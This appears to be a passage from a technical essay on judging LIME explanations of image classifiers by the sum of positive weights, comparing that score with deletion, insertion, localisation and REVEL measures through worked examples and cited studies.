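| Very large number | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

All four networks give the same answer for every mask, but S+ more than doubles from the first row to the last while the fit gets steadily worse. Ranking these networks by S+ would put the one with the least accurate surrogate first.

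Rescaling of this kind is routine. Many networks are overconfident, and temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by one number, which engineers choose using held-out data. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) applied it to a VGG16 network for CIFAR-100, and the typical gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.04 without changing its predicted classes. A developer could often raise S+ by doing the reverse and multiplying the logits by a number greater than one.

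Scafarto and colleagues also compared explanations before and after calibration for several networks. The heat maps changed most for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, two methods that, like LIME, use only the network's outputs. For these two, hiding the highlighted pixels removed a larger share of the initial confidence after calibration. The explanations became somewhat more faithful while the networks became less confident, whereas someone who prefers large weights would expect the opposite. But the experiments did not include LIME. For text, an earlier paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), found that explanations made by removing one word at a time were about as good after calibration with temperature scaling as before.

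### Explaining logits instead of probabilities

One possible remedy is to run LIME on the logits, before the network maps them to the range from 0 to 1. In the three-patch example, this makes the surrogate exact at every scale, since each patch adds a fixed amount to the logit. But S+ is then proportional to the scale, so doubling the logits raises it from 6 to 12, and it has no upper limit.

Networks with more than two classes add another difficulty. They compute one logit z for each class and convert them all with the softmax function, which gives class c the probability

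p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(z_k)

Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^t and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that t may depend on the picture, so two networks can give identical probabilities for every input and still have very different explanations of their logits. They wrote about gradient-based methods, but the argument also applies to LIME. If a patch adds 3 to the logit of every class, it has no influence on any prediction, but LIME gives it a weight of 3 when explaining a logit and 0 when explaining a probability.

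Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the output is close to 0 or 1. The size of that effect follows from a theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). For Grad-CAM, which builds heat maps from a network's internal activations and gradients, the map for a probability is

E_c(probability) = p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (E_c − E_k)

where E_c and E_k are the maps for the logits of classes c and k. The subtraction removes regions that support both classes equally. The probabilities in front shrink the whole map when the network is confident, because the p_k of the other classes add up to 1 − p_c. If the differences between the maps stay the same, the factor p_c(1 − p_c) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. LIME suffers less from this because it mostly uses half-hidden copies, on which networks tend to be less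 sure. A network that stays confident on those copies will still get small weights, as in the example where the logit went from 2 to 6.

There is no settled convention on whether to explain probabilities or logits. Telnoff and colleagues explained class probabilities, whereas in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that covers LIME, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the output to be explained as a logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that average gradients along a path did better with logits.

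The log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a compromise. Anyone who has the probabilities can calculate them, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change them. For two classes they equal the logit in the first example, so they double when the logits do. They also give a lot of weight to changes that hardly matter. A patch that raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.999999 adds 6.9 to the log odds, while one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 4.4.

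### Dividing by the change in output

Another remedy is to divide S+ by f(original) − f(replacement), the difference between the outputs for the intact and the fully masked picture. This works for the network that needs only the face, where the ratio stays at 1 after doubling. It works less well for the three patches, where the ratio still rises from 1.04 to 1.50 as the logits grow.

The ratio also changes what the score means. For an additive classifier, S+ equals the change in output plus S-, so

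S+ / (f(original) − f(replacement)) = 1 + S- / (f(original) − f(replacement))

For the dog on the sofa, this ratio is 0.75/0.65 ≈ 1.15. The ratio is lowest, at 1, when no patch counts against the class, and it rises with the amount of opposing evidence, so it would be odd to still call a higher value better.

Like the positive share, the ratio doesn't show the size of the effect, so it loses one of the best arguments for using S+. It also becomes unstable when the divisor is small, as it might be for the husky photograph with mean colours. If the fully masked picture has a higher output than the original, the ratio is negative.

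Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied a similar problem with a version of the deletion test for text classifiers, which averages the drop in output as words disappear in order of importance. They showed that the best possible score depends on the classifier. Two of their examples are linear models with four inputs and these weights:

- 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4
- 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2

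Both models output 1 when all inputs are present, and the correct explanation of each is known. But the correct explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mainly on one input. S+ avoids this particular error because it is 1 for both.

Edin and colleagues' solution is to search for the orders of removal with the highest and lowest scores for each classifier and input, and to report where the actual score falls between them. They tested it on 12 language models and eight explanation methods, including LIME. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, between the rankings before and after this correction was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 1 for models. They conclude that uncorrected scores are good enough for comparing methods on one model, but that comparing models requires the correction, even if the models differ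 only in their random seeds. The search took about a minute for a text with 100 features, so an equivalent for images would lose the speed that makes S+ attractive.

### When large weights count as a fault

*Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness* (Vora and Samala, 2022), the closest published test of LIME's weights as a score for classifiers, proposes that large weights are a sign of weakness rather than strength. The paper concerns adversarial attacks, which change a picture too little for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. A network's robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it still classifies correctly under such an attack. Measuring it usually requires the network's internal parameters, labelled pictures and a lot of computation. LIME needs neither the parameters nor the labels.

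Their brittle-score is the average absolute weight,

brittle-score = (1 / nd) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |w_ij|

where n is the number of pictures, d the number of features and w_ij the weight of feature j in picture i. They argue that the output of a robust network shouldn't change much when the input changes a little, so its gradient should be small, and they use LIME's weights as a stand-in for the gradient.

They first trained three small networks on handwritten digits, each with and without adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. With 1,000 digits, the adversarially trained version of each network had the lower brittle-score. The explanations of the robust networks also looked sharper. They then tested 15 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, using 1,000 masked copies per picture. The next table gives their brittle-scores, with robust accuracy in brackets.

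| Pictures | Number used | Standard network | Least robust defended network | Most robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.6028 (0%) | 0.5984 (41.44%) | 0.5956 (66.56%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 0.6073 (3.95%) | 0.6012 (18.95%) | 0.5977 (36.88%) |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.74341 (0%) | 0.74314 (26.24%) | 0.74309 (38.14%) |

In all three collections, the score never rises as robust accuracy increases. Random scores would produce this order for the five CIFAR-100 networks only once in 120 tries, so the pattern is probably not pure chance, unless the selection of networks favoured it.

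The score falls only slightly, though, by about 1.2% on CIFAR-10, 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.04% on ImageNet. Vora and Samala report no standard errors, confidence intervals or repeated runs. The ImageNet gap is 0.00032 over 100 pictures, which would exceed two standard errors only if the difference between the two networks had a standard deviation below 0.0016 across pictures. The CIFAR-10 gap is 0.0072 over 3,000 pictures, so the standard deviation could be almost 0.2. The CIFAR results are therefore much easier to believe than the ImageNet one.

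The values are hard to interpret. With a very wide kernel and outputs between 0 and 1, the squared weights add up to at most 1, because R² can't exceed 1 and the variance of the output can't exceed 1/4. The average absolute weight over d superpixels is then at most 1/√d, which is 0.32 for ten superpixels and 0.10 for 100. Scores of 0.60 and 0.74 are far above these limits. Vora and Samala may have explained logits, or divided the sum by something other than the number of superpixels, but they don't state which output they explained.

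Differences in confidence could also explain the order of the networks. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from the same leaderboard with ordinarily trained counterparts and found that the robust ones were generally less confident, in both correct and incorrect predictions. Lower confidence often means smaller weights, whether or not the network is robust. One exception was a design that normalises the features inside the network. It had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training, so architecture alone can change the scale of the outputs.

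However, confidence alone would suggest gaps larger than 1%, let alone 0.04%. The brittle-score seems to contain a large component that hardly varies between networks. The link to the gradient is also weak at LIME's usual settings, because an attack makes small changes to a complete picture, while LIME compares copies with about half their superpixels hidden.

Vora and Samala's result does not directly show that robust networks have a lower S+, because S+ is half the total of the absolute sum and the net sum. For example, weights of 0.50 and −0.30 have an absolute sum of 0.80 and an S+ of 0.50, while weights of 0.60 and −0.05 have a lower absolute sum (0.65) but a higher S+ (0.60). Even so, the two scores will often rank classifiers in opposite orders. If all weights are positive, the absolute sum equals S+, and a high value would be a defect under the brittle-score but a merit under S+.

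Vora and Samala presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, and nobody appears to have replicated it since. The most closely related later study, *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), uses LIME to find irrelevant or unstable features and then trains the network to depend on them less. It also links LIME to robustness but doesn't test whether the average size of the weights predicts robust accuracy.

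### Other scores that follow confidence

The deletion and insertion tests have the same weakness when they compare networks, and the evidence for it is much stronger in their case. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) applied nine explanation methods, including LIME, to 12 ImageNet networks. Five had ordinary training, five had adversarial training, and two used AdvProp, which trains on ordinary and attacked pictures together. On pictures that both versions of an architecture classified correctly, average confidence ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for the ordinary networks and from 0.41 to 0.66 for the adversarially trained ones.

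The adversarially trained networks always did better than the ordinary ones on deletion and worse on insertion. A less confident network tends to get a smaller area in both tests, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score. The Spearman correlation between a network's average confidence and its average deletion area was 0.88. For single pictures, pooled over ten networks and all nine methods, it was 0.78.

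In one example, a photograph of a pay phone, the heat maps for an ordinary and an adversarially trained GoogLeNet looked much alike, yet the adversarially trained network scored better on deletion and the ordinary one on insertion. For methods like LIME, the two kinds of network did not differ significantly on measures of whether the heat maps covered the labelled object. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using deletion and insertion to compare networks whose confidence is distributed differently.

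The two AdvProp networks help separate confidence from robustness. They withstood 69% and 74% of the attacks in this study, compared with 36% for the adversarially trained network of the same architecture, but their confidence was about 0.90, similar to the ordinary network's. Their deletion scores also resembled the ordinary network's, so deletion seems to have followed confidence more than robustness. The same networks would make a good test of the brittle-score, which should be low for them if it measures robustness and close to the ordinary network's if it measures confidence.

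Even a random explanation gets different scores from different networks. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. A random explanation scored 0.115 for EfficientNet and 0.233 for ResNet50V2, while a map of EfficientNet's gradients scored 0.229. Comparing scores across the two networks would rank the random explanation for ResNet50V2 above the gradient map for EfficientNet.

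These tests measure more than confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined 1,000 short texts and found weak to moderate correlations between confidence and deletion area within a single model, ranging from −0.38 to +0.25 across four configurations. The correlation of 0.78 for pictures comes from pooling ten networks, so it partly reflects differences between the networks. Confidence may therefore be a more serious problem when comparing networks than when comparing pictures classified by the same network.

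Saini and Manikandan (2026) followed this caution in *FedXCrop*, a study of networks that recognise crop diseases. They compared a network trained on one central server with networks that several simulated farms had trained without pooling their pictures. For Grad-CAM, the central network had a deletion area of 0.393 and the others had 0.319 to 0.366, which would make the others' explanations look better. But their insertion scores, 0.743 to 0.778, were slightly worse than the central network's 0.783. Saini and Manikandan note that such differences also depend on how each network reacts to altered pictures and "do not isolate explanation quality", so they used the scores only to compare methods on the same network.

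### When a comparison is still informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that feature weights have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. A fair comparison of two classifiers by S+ needs at least the same pictures, segmentation, replacement image, masks, kernel, penalty and output scale. The explanations should also be for the same class. If each is for its classifier's top prediction, one sum may describe support for "husky" and the other support for "sofa".

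Using probabilities for both networks doesn't guarantee a common scale, because one network may be much more confident than the other. A user can reduce this difference by choosing a temperature T for each network so that their average confidence on the intact pictures matches. This doesn't require running the networks again, because raising each class's stored probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. LIME can then refit its surrogates to the adjusted outputs. The networks may still differ in confidence on the masked copies, so the output for the fully masked picture and R² are worth reporting alongside S+.

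Sampling noise does not cancel out between classifiers either. It adds more to S+ for the classifier that the surrogate fits less closely, even if LIME uses the same masks for both. Taking the weights from a second run, as described earlier, removes most of this excess.

With these precautions, a difference in S+ can show a difference in how two networks behave. Suppose an engineer retrains a network on pictures with random patches covered, and average S+ falls from 0.80 to 0.45 while S- and the output for intact pictures stay the same. If the surrogates fit well, the output for fully masked pictures must have risen by about 0.35. The retrained network stays more confident when patches are masked. This may be good if it can still recognise the object and bad if it now outputs "dog" for flat patches of colour, but the lower sum would describe the change accurately in either case.

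## Whether the positive weight falls on the regions that matter

S+ depends on how large the positive weights are but not on which superpixels have them. Suppose an explanation of the dog picture swaps the weights of the face and the sofa, so that the sofa gets 0.50 and the face −0.10. The classifier still relies mainly on the face, so this explanation is badly wrong, but its S+ is still 0.75. S+ is the same for all 24 ways of assigning the four weights to the four superpixels.

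The deletion test exposes the swap, because it hides the superpixels in order of weight and the wrong weights produce the wrong order.

| Superpixels hidden | Correct weights: latest one hidden | Output | Swapped weights: latest one hidden | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |
| 1 | face | 0.30 | sofa | 0.90 |
| 2 | body | 0.10 | body | 0.70 |
| 3 | wall | 0.05 | wall | 0.65 |
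| 4 | sofa | 0.15 | face | 0.15 |

The trapezoid rule gives the area under each curve. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the first and last outputs count half:

correct weights: 0.25 · (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.075) ≈ 0.23

swapped weights: 0.25 · (0.40 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.075) ≈ 0.68

A small area is good here. Hiding the patches in random order gives 0.475 on average, so the swapped weights do worse than chance.

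S+ predicts one point on this curve. If the classifier is additive and the weights are right, hiding every superpixel with a positive weight lowers the output by exactly S+, here from 0.80 to 0.05. The swapped weights predict the same drop of 0.75, but hiding the sofa, body and wall lowers the output only to 0.65.

LIME's regression would not return the swapped weights for this classifier, because they fit so badly that R² over all 16 masks is about −1.4. But smaller misplacements do occur, and S+ does not detect them. No fill colour made the band-aid the top superpixel in the photograph that Lindl and colleagues used, and random error can give a patch of background a higher weight than a patch of the object.

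### Hiding and restoring patches in order

With f_k for the output after the k highest-weighted of d superpixels have gone, the deletion area is

A = (1/d) · Σₖ (f_{k−1} + f_k) / 2, for k from 1 to d

The insertion area uses the same formula, but f_k is now the output when only the top k superpixels are visible. It is 0.72 for the correct weights and 0.27 for the swapped ones.

For both explanations of the dog, the deletion and insertion areas add up to 0.95. If the classifier is additive, this holds for any order of patches, because the outputs for the top k patches alone and for the picture without them always add up to f(original) + f(replacement), here 0.80 + 0.15. The two tests then give the same information. They differ only when patches interact, and that difference is useful. For example, a classifier might output 1 or 0 depending on the face and body, but not on the sofa or wall.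 For an additive classifier with the same two end points, the areas would add up to 1.

| Classifier | Order of superpixels | Deletion area | Insertion area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both face and body | face, body, sofa, wall | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Needs either one | face, body, sofa, wall | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Needs either one | face, sofa, wall, body | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.75 |

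With the correct order, the total is below 1 when both patches are required and above 1 when either patch is enough. S+ and R² could not distinguish these two classifiers.

In the bottom row, where the evidence is redundant, an explanation that ranks the face first and the body last gets the best possible insertion area and the worst possible deletion area, because it identifies only one of the two sufficient patches. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, argue that deletion assumes a single correct explanation and so penalises a map that captures one of several valid ones. This objection is fair for methods that look for one sufficient region, but LIME gives both patches a weight of about 0.5, so a poor deletion score for LIME would usually point to a real omission.

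Large highlighted areas are another weakness. Singh and colleagues compared two heat maps for the same handwritten digit on a noisy background. One marked about 25% of the picture and the other about 89%, yet their insertion areas were almost the same, at 0.981 and 0.986, and both had a deletion area of 0.118. Their alternative, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), divides the heat map at a threshold and calculates

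MSI = base score − share of the picture above the threshold

The base score is high if the network classifies well from the highlighted pixels and badly from the rest, and if its accuracy stays high as the most relevant pixels appear and falls as they disappear. The two maps had nearly equal base scores (0.864 and 0.868), but the small one had an MSI of 0.617 and the large one had an MSI of −0.019.

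This is the same correction that Evolved Explanations needed when huge superpixels got large weights. But MSI gives equal weight to one percentage point of area and one point of base score, and nothing in the argument requires that rate. MSI also depends on the threshold, which Singh and colleagues suggest choosing to maximise the score. They did not test LIME. They trained their own explanation method with an approximation of the same goals, so its high MSI is weak evidence that the measure is right.

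Both deletion and insertion also show the network pictures unlike those it learned from, so a drop in output may come from the picture being unfamiliar rather than from the missing evidence. One older remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on pictures with pixels removed, but it takes a lot of computation, can only score a method over a whole dataset, and tests a different network from the one being explained.

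If the test uses the same fill as LIME did, any reaction the network has to the fill itself affects both the weights and the test result. If the network responds badly to grey patches, for example, the test would seem to confirm the explanation. Running the test with a different fill is a simple precaution.

The tests are still in common use despite these problems. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports both areas for explanations of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network trained on pictures and captions. Its method starts from a fixed number of regions. Among six settings from 4 to 16 regions, the insertion score was best with 8 and the deletion score with 16, so the best number depends on which test the user prefers. The experiments with adversarially trained networks showed that neither test is safe for comparing networks that differ in confidence.

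### Whether the highlighted patches are enough

Shah and Sheppard called an explanation sufficient if the network still classifies the picture correctly from the highlighted superpixels alone. Besides the cats and dogs described earlier, they tested five kinds of flower. With 25 superpixels visible, the network recognised 84% of daisies, compared with 97% from whole photographs. For dandelions the figures were 29% and 67%. The network recognised roses and sunflowers more accurately from 25 superpixels than from whole photographs, which Shah and Sheppard took as a sign that LIME had filtered out noise.

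A less flattering explanation for the roses and sunflowers is that Shah and Sheppard always ran LIME for the correct class, even when the network had misclassified the photograph. Keeping the superpixels with positive weights for "rose" removes evidence for the other flowers, so the network's predictions for some pictures would move towards the right answer simply because LIME was run for the correct class. An explanation of the predicted class would not have this advantage.

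The test also needs a control. The network did much better on cats than on dogs when shown a single superpixel. Shah and Sheppard suggest that dogs are more varied and need more evidence. Another possible explanation is that the network tends to answer "cat" when most of the picture is blank, in which case almost any superpixel would have been "sufficient" for a cat. Showing the network an equal number of randomly chosen superpixels would distinguish between the two explanations.

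They also trained new networks on only the highlighted superpixels and tested them on whole photographs. With five superpixels per picture, the new networks reached an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of about 90% for both cats and dogs. Networks trained on the same pictures in full reached 97%. Yet the original network often failed to recognise a dog from those five superpixels. The superpixels evidently contained enough information for a new network to learn to tell cats from dogs, but not always what the original network needed. The original network's response is better evidence for judging an explanation of that network, since a new network might learn to recognise dogs by their sofas if dogs were usually photographed on them.

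### Positive weight inside an object's outline

Localisation tests compare an explanation with a mask that a person has drawn around the relevant object. The simplest version for LIME is the share of S+ inside the mask,

share inside = Σⱼ max(wⱼ, 0) · rⱼ / S+

where rⱼ is the fraction of superpixel j that lies inside the mask. For the dog, the face and body contribute 0.70 of the 0.75, a share of 0.93. With the swapped weights only the body's 0.20 lies inside, and the share is 0.27.

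Cedro and Chlebus (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, proposed a version for pixels, the Positive Attribution Ratio. It divides the positive relevance of the pixels inside the mask by the positive relevance of all pixels:

ratio = Σ_{p in mask} max(R_p, 0) / Σ_p max(R_p, 0)

where R_p is the relevance of pixel p. If every pixel receives the full weight of its superpixel, large superpixels count for more. Suppose the face covers 10% of the dog picture, the body 15%, the sofa 25% and the wall 50%. The ratio is then (5 + 3)/(5 + 3 + 2.5) ≈ 0.76 instead of 0.93, because the wall's small weight spreads over half the picture. Dividing each weight by the size of its superpixel before colouring in the pixels restores 0.93.

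Sampling noise also lowers the share. In the earlier example, 100 irrelevant superpixels added about 0.5 to S+. If 30% of that fell inside the dog's outline, the share would drop from 0.93 to (0.70 + 0.15)/(0.75 + 0.50) = 0.68, even though the estimates for the four original patches stayed the same.

Dual-Polarity Precision also gives credit for negative weight outside the mask. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, define it as

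DPP = ½ · (share of positive relevance inside + share of negative relevance outside)

If superpixels count equally, the score for the dog is (0.93 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.97. The second share is 1 because the only negative weight belongs to the sofa. The swapped weights score (0.27 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.13. If the negative weights are missing, as in LIME's standard display, the second share counts as 0 and even the correct explanation scores only 0.47.

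A random map with positive and negative values scores 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the mask. If the mask covers a share m of the picture, about m of the positive relevance falls inside it and about 1 − m of the negative relevance falls outside, and these shares average 0.5. A perfect explanation of a picture with no opposing evidence also scores 0.5, so the two shares are more informative separately.

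### Larger networks and radiologists' marks

Cedro and Chlebus tested in both of their studies whether larger networks have better-placed explanations. In 2024 they trained four ResNets, with 18 to 101 layers, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and explained them with three gradient-based methods. Accuracy fell from 98.4% for the smallest network to 95.9% for the largest. In 11 of 12 tests, the placement of relevance did not differ significantly between the networks. In the other test, relevance was significantly better placed for the smallest network than for the largest, but each network was trained only once, so chance differences in training could explain the result.

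The 2026 study used 11 networks, three datasets, five explanation methods and three training runs per network. It ran 90 tests of network size, and there was no significant difference in 48 of them. The largest network came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. The differences were mostly negligible or small. The study did not test LIME. The closest method it used was feature permutation, which swaps square patches between pictures and records how the network's performance changes.

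These results are evidence against the idea that a larger network automatically has better explanations. They are weaker evidence that size makes no difference, because many of the scores are close to what random maps would get. For the three gradient-based methods that produce signed values, DPP was between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network on every dataset, so it could hardly reveal an advantage for any network.

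The mask size gives a similar baseline for the other scores. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, so a random map scores about m. A random map with only positive values, like those of Grad-CAM, scores about m/2 on DPP.

| Pictures | Average share of picture in mask | Rank accuracy, all networks and methods | DPP of a random positive map | DPP of Grad-CAM |
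|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 | 0.091 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 | 0.149 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

Cedro and Chlebus use 0 as the baseline for Grad-CAM and describe its scores on the cat and dog images as clearly higher. But the score expected by chance is m/2, and most of Grad-CAM's scores are only slightly better than that.

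The X-rays of collapsed lungs are the most worrying case. The networks ranked a diseased X-ray above a healthy one 77% to 87% of the time, but the explanations barely touched the marked areas. The networks may have relied on something else in the X-rays, such as an imaging artefact. The explanation methods may also have missed what the networks used, or the marked areas, which cover 1.4% of the picture on average, may have been too small for such coarse maps to hit. We can't tell which of these happened from localisation scores alone.

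Qin and colleagues ran the closest test for LIME-style weights, comparing them with radiologists' marks. In the median case, 41% of the positive weight of the top eight superpixels lay inside the ellipses the radiologists had drawn, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 23% to 55%. The median varied by finding, from 24% for partly collapsed lungs to 63% for fluid around the lungs, though each of these groups had only five cases.

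Two of the study's other measures look much better. The eight superpixels covered a median of 97% of the marked area, and in 23 of 24 cases at least one of them had a tenth of its area inside an ellipse. Both are easy to satisfy if the superpixels are large. The study also shifts the ellipses to random positions and repeats the comparison, which is a better idea. The contrast in heat between the inside and outside of the true ellipses was a median of 2.3 standard deviations above the average for the shifted ones. Shifting the ellipses gives each picture a baseline that accounts for the size and shape of the marks, so it would be worth using with the share inside as well.

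### When a faithful explanation looks wrong to people

Localisation measures how well an explanation agrees with the person who drew the mask, while faithfulness is its agreement with the classifier. The two coincide only if the classifier relies on the regions that the person considers relevant, and people often run LIME to find out whether it does.

The swapped weights can illustrate the difference, because they are the correct explanation of another classifier, one that recognises "dog" mainly by the sofa:

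f = 0.15 − 0.10 · face + 0.20 · body + 0.50 · sofa + 0.05 · wall

This gives four combinations of classifier and explanation.

| Classifier relies mainly on | Explanation favours | S+ | Deletion area | Share inside the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Face | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Face | Sofa | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Sofa | Sofa | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Sofa | Face | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The deletion area is low exactly when the explanation is faithful, whereas a high share inside means exactly that the explanation favours the face, even if the classifier does not. Someone who used localisation to choose between explanations of the sofa classifier would pick the false one and have no reason to suspect the classifier. S+ doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful or whether it favours the face.

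This risk arises in practice. The newsgroup explanation that highlighted "Posting" was valuable because readers would not consider that word relevant, and the identification codes on scanned documents are a similar case. Qin and colleagues' network gave a 98% probability that an X-ray showed fluid in the lungs. Almost all the weight went to the word "edema", the medical term for the condition, in the accompanying clinical notes. If the network simply repeated the notes, a faithful explanation should give the lungs little weight, even if a radiologist can clearly see the fluid there.

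A low share inside the mask therefore needs a follow-up check, such as hiding the whole marked object and running the classifier again. Hiding the dog's face and body lowers the face classifier's output from 0.80 to 0.10, but the sofa classifier's only to 0.70. For an additive classifier, the drop should equal the sum of all the weights inside the mask, positive and negative. That sum is 0.70 for the explanation that favours the face and 0.10 for the one that favours the sofa, so one extra run identifies the faithful explanation for each classifier. With a real network, the match would be looser because of interactions and the effect of such a large gap in the picture.

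Cedro and Chlebus accept that masks may omit context that matters to a diagnosis. Their localisation scores are still useful for auditing a classifier if other evidence shows that the explanations are faithful. A low score is then evidence about the classifier and a poor reason to discard the explanation.

### Scoring several properties at once

Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2023), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, propose five separate measures for LIME and similar methods. Three of them compare the probabilities of the classifier and the surrogate for all classes together. They use the expression

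1 − |f(x) − g(x)| / C

where C is the largest possible distance between two sets of probabilities, so the result is between 0 and 1.

- **Local concordance** applies this to the original picture.
- **Local fidelity** averages it over masked copies.
- **Prescriptivity** hides the most important positive superpixels until the surrogate predicts another class, then applies the expression to that picture.
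- **Conciseness** scales the sizes of the weights so that the largest is 1, and averages one minus each scaled weight so that a single non-zero weight gives a score of 1.
- **Robustness** is the average similarity of explanations from repeated runs.

A simplified calculation for the dog shows what each measure can detect. It uses only the classes "dog" and "not dog", treats the surrogate's outputs as probabilities, averages local fidelity over all 16 masks, and assumes that every run returns the same weights.

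| Measure | Correct weights | Weights of face and sofa swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 1 | 1 |
| Local fidelity | 1 | 0.70 |
| Prescriptivity | 1 | 0.40 |
| Conciseness | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 |

Concordance misses the swap because both surrogates predict 0.80 for the intact picture. Conciseness, like S+, misses it because it depends only on the set of weights. Prescriptivity detects it most clearly. The swapped surrogate predicts that hiding the sofa will lower the output to 0.30 and change the class to "not dog", but the classifier's output rises to 0.90.

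Sevillano-García and colleagues applied the measures to explanations of an EfficientNet-B2 network on four collections of small pictures. They divided each picture into 36 to 144 square patches and hid patches by filling them with grey. As the number of patches rose, concordance and fidelity improved, while prescriptivity and robustness got worse. Conciseness fell up to 64 patches and then rose. They point out that part of the gain in fidelity comes from the patch size itself, because hiding a few small patches changes a picture less than hiding a few large ones.

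They also varied the number of masked copies from 100 to 800. Robustness improved steadily, while concordance and fidelity changed little after the first few hundred copies. The paper describes prescriptivity as unaffected, but in its own significance tests the difference between 100 and 600 copies has a p-value below 0.001 on all four collections, so the effect may be small but is unlikely to be due to chance.

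REVEL therefore doesn't identify the best number of patches. Users would choose many patches for a close fit near the original picture and few for repeatable explanations. *X-SHIELD* (2024) states that no objective measure is known for selecting the best explanation method. Combining the five scores into one would only move the disagreement to how much each should count. REVEL also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If every weight shrinks by a factor of 100, its conciseness score stays the same but S+ shrinks with them, so a study could reasonably report both.

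### What to report beside the sum

R² takes the least computation to add, because LIME has already calculated it. The next easiest check takes two runs of the network and compares S+ with the actual rise in output when only the superpixels with positive weights are shown. A large gap means that the weights are misplaced or that the superpixels interact. In a picture with 100 superpixels, it is better to show only the top five and compare the rise with the sum of their weights. Otherwise about half of the irrelevant superpixels will be visible, because random error gives them positive weights, and many networks could recognise the dog from any half of the picture.

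Deletion and insertion areas require more runs of the classifier, so it may only be practical to compute them for a sample of images. They should be reported alongside the areas for a random order of regions, and should use a different fill from the one LIME used. If someone has outlined the object, S+ can be split into the sums inside and outside the outline. These sums preserve the size of the effect, which a ratio discards. The report should also give the share of the image that the outline covers and the drop in the classifier's output when the object is hidden.

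For the classifier that relies on the face, the additions would look like this:

| Quantity | Correct weights | Swapped weights |
|---|---|---|
| S+ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| R² over all 16 masks | 1 | −1.4 |
| Actual rise from showing the positive superpixels | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Deletion area (random order: 0.475) | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Insertion area (random order: 0.475) | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| S+ inside / outside the dog | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.55 |
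| Drop from hiding the dog, predicted / actual | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.70 |
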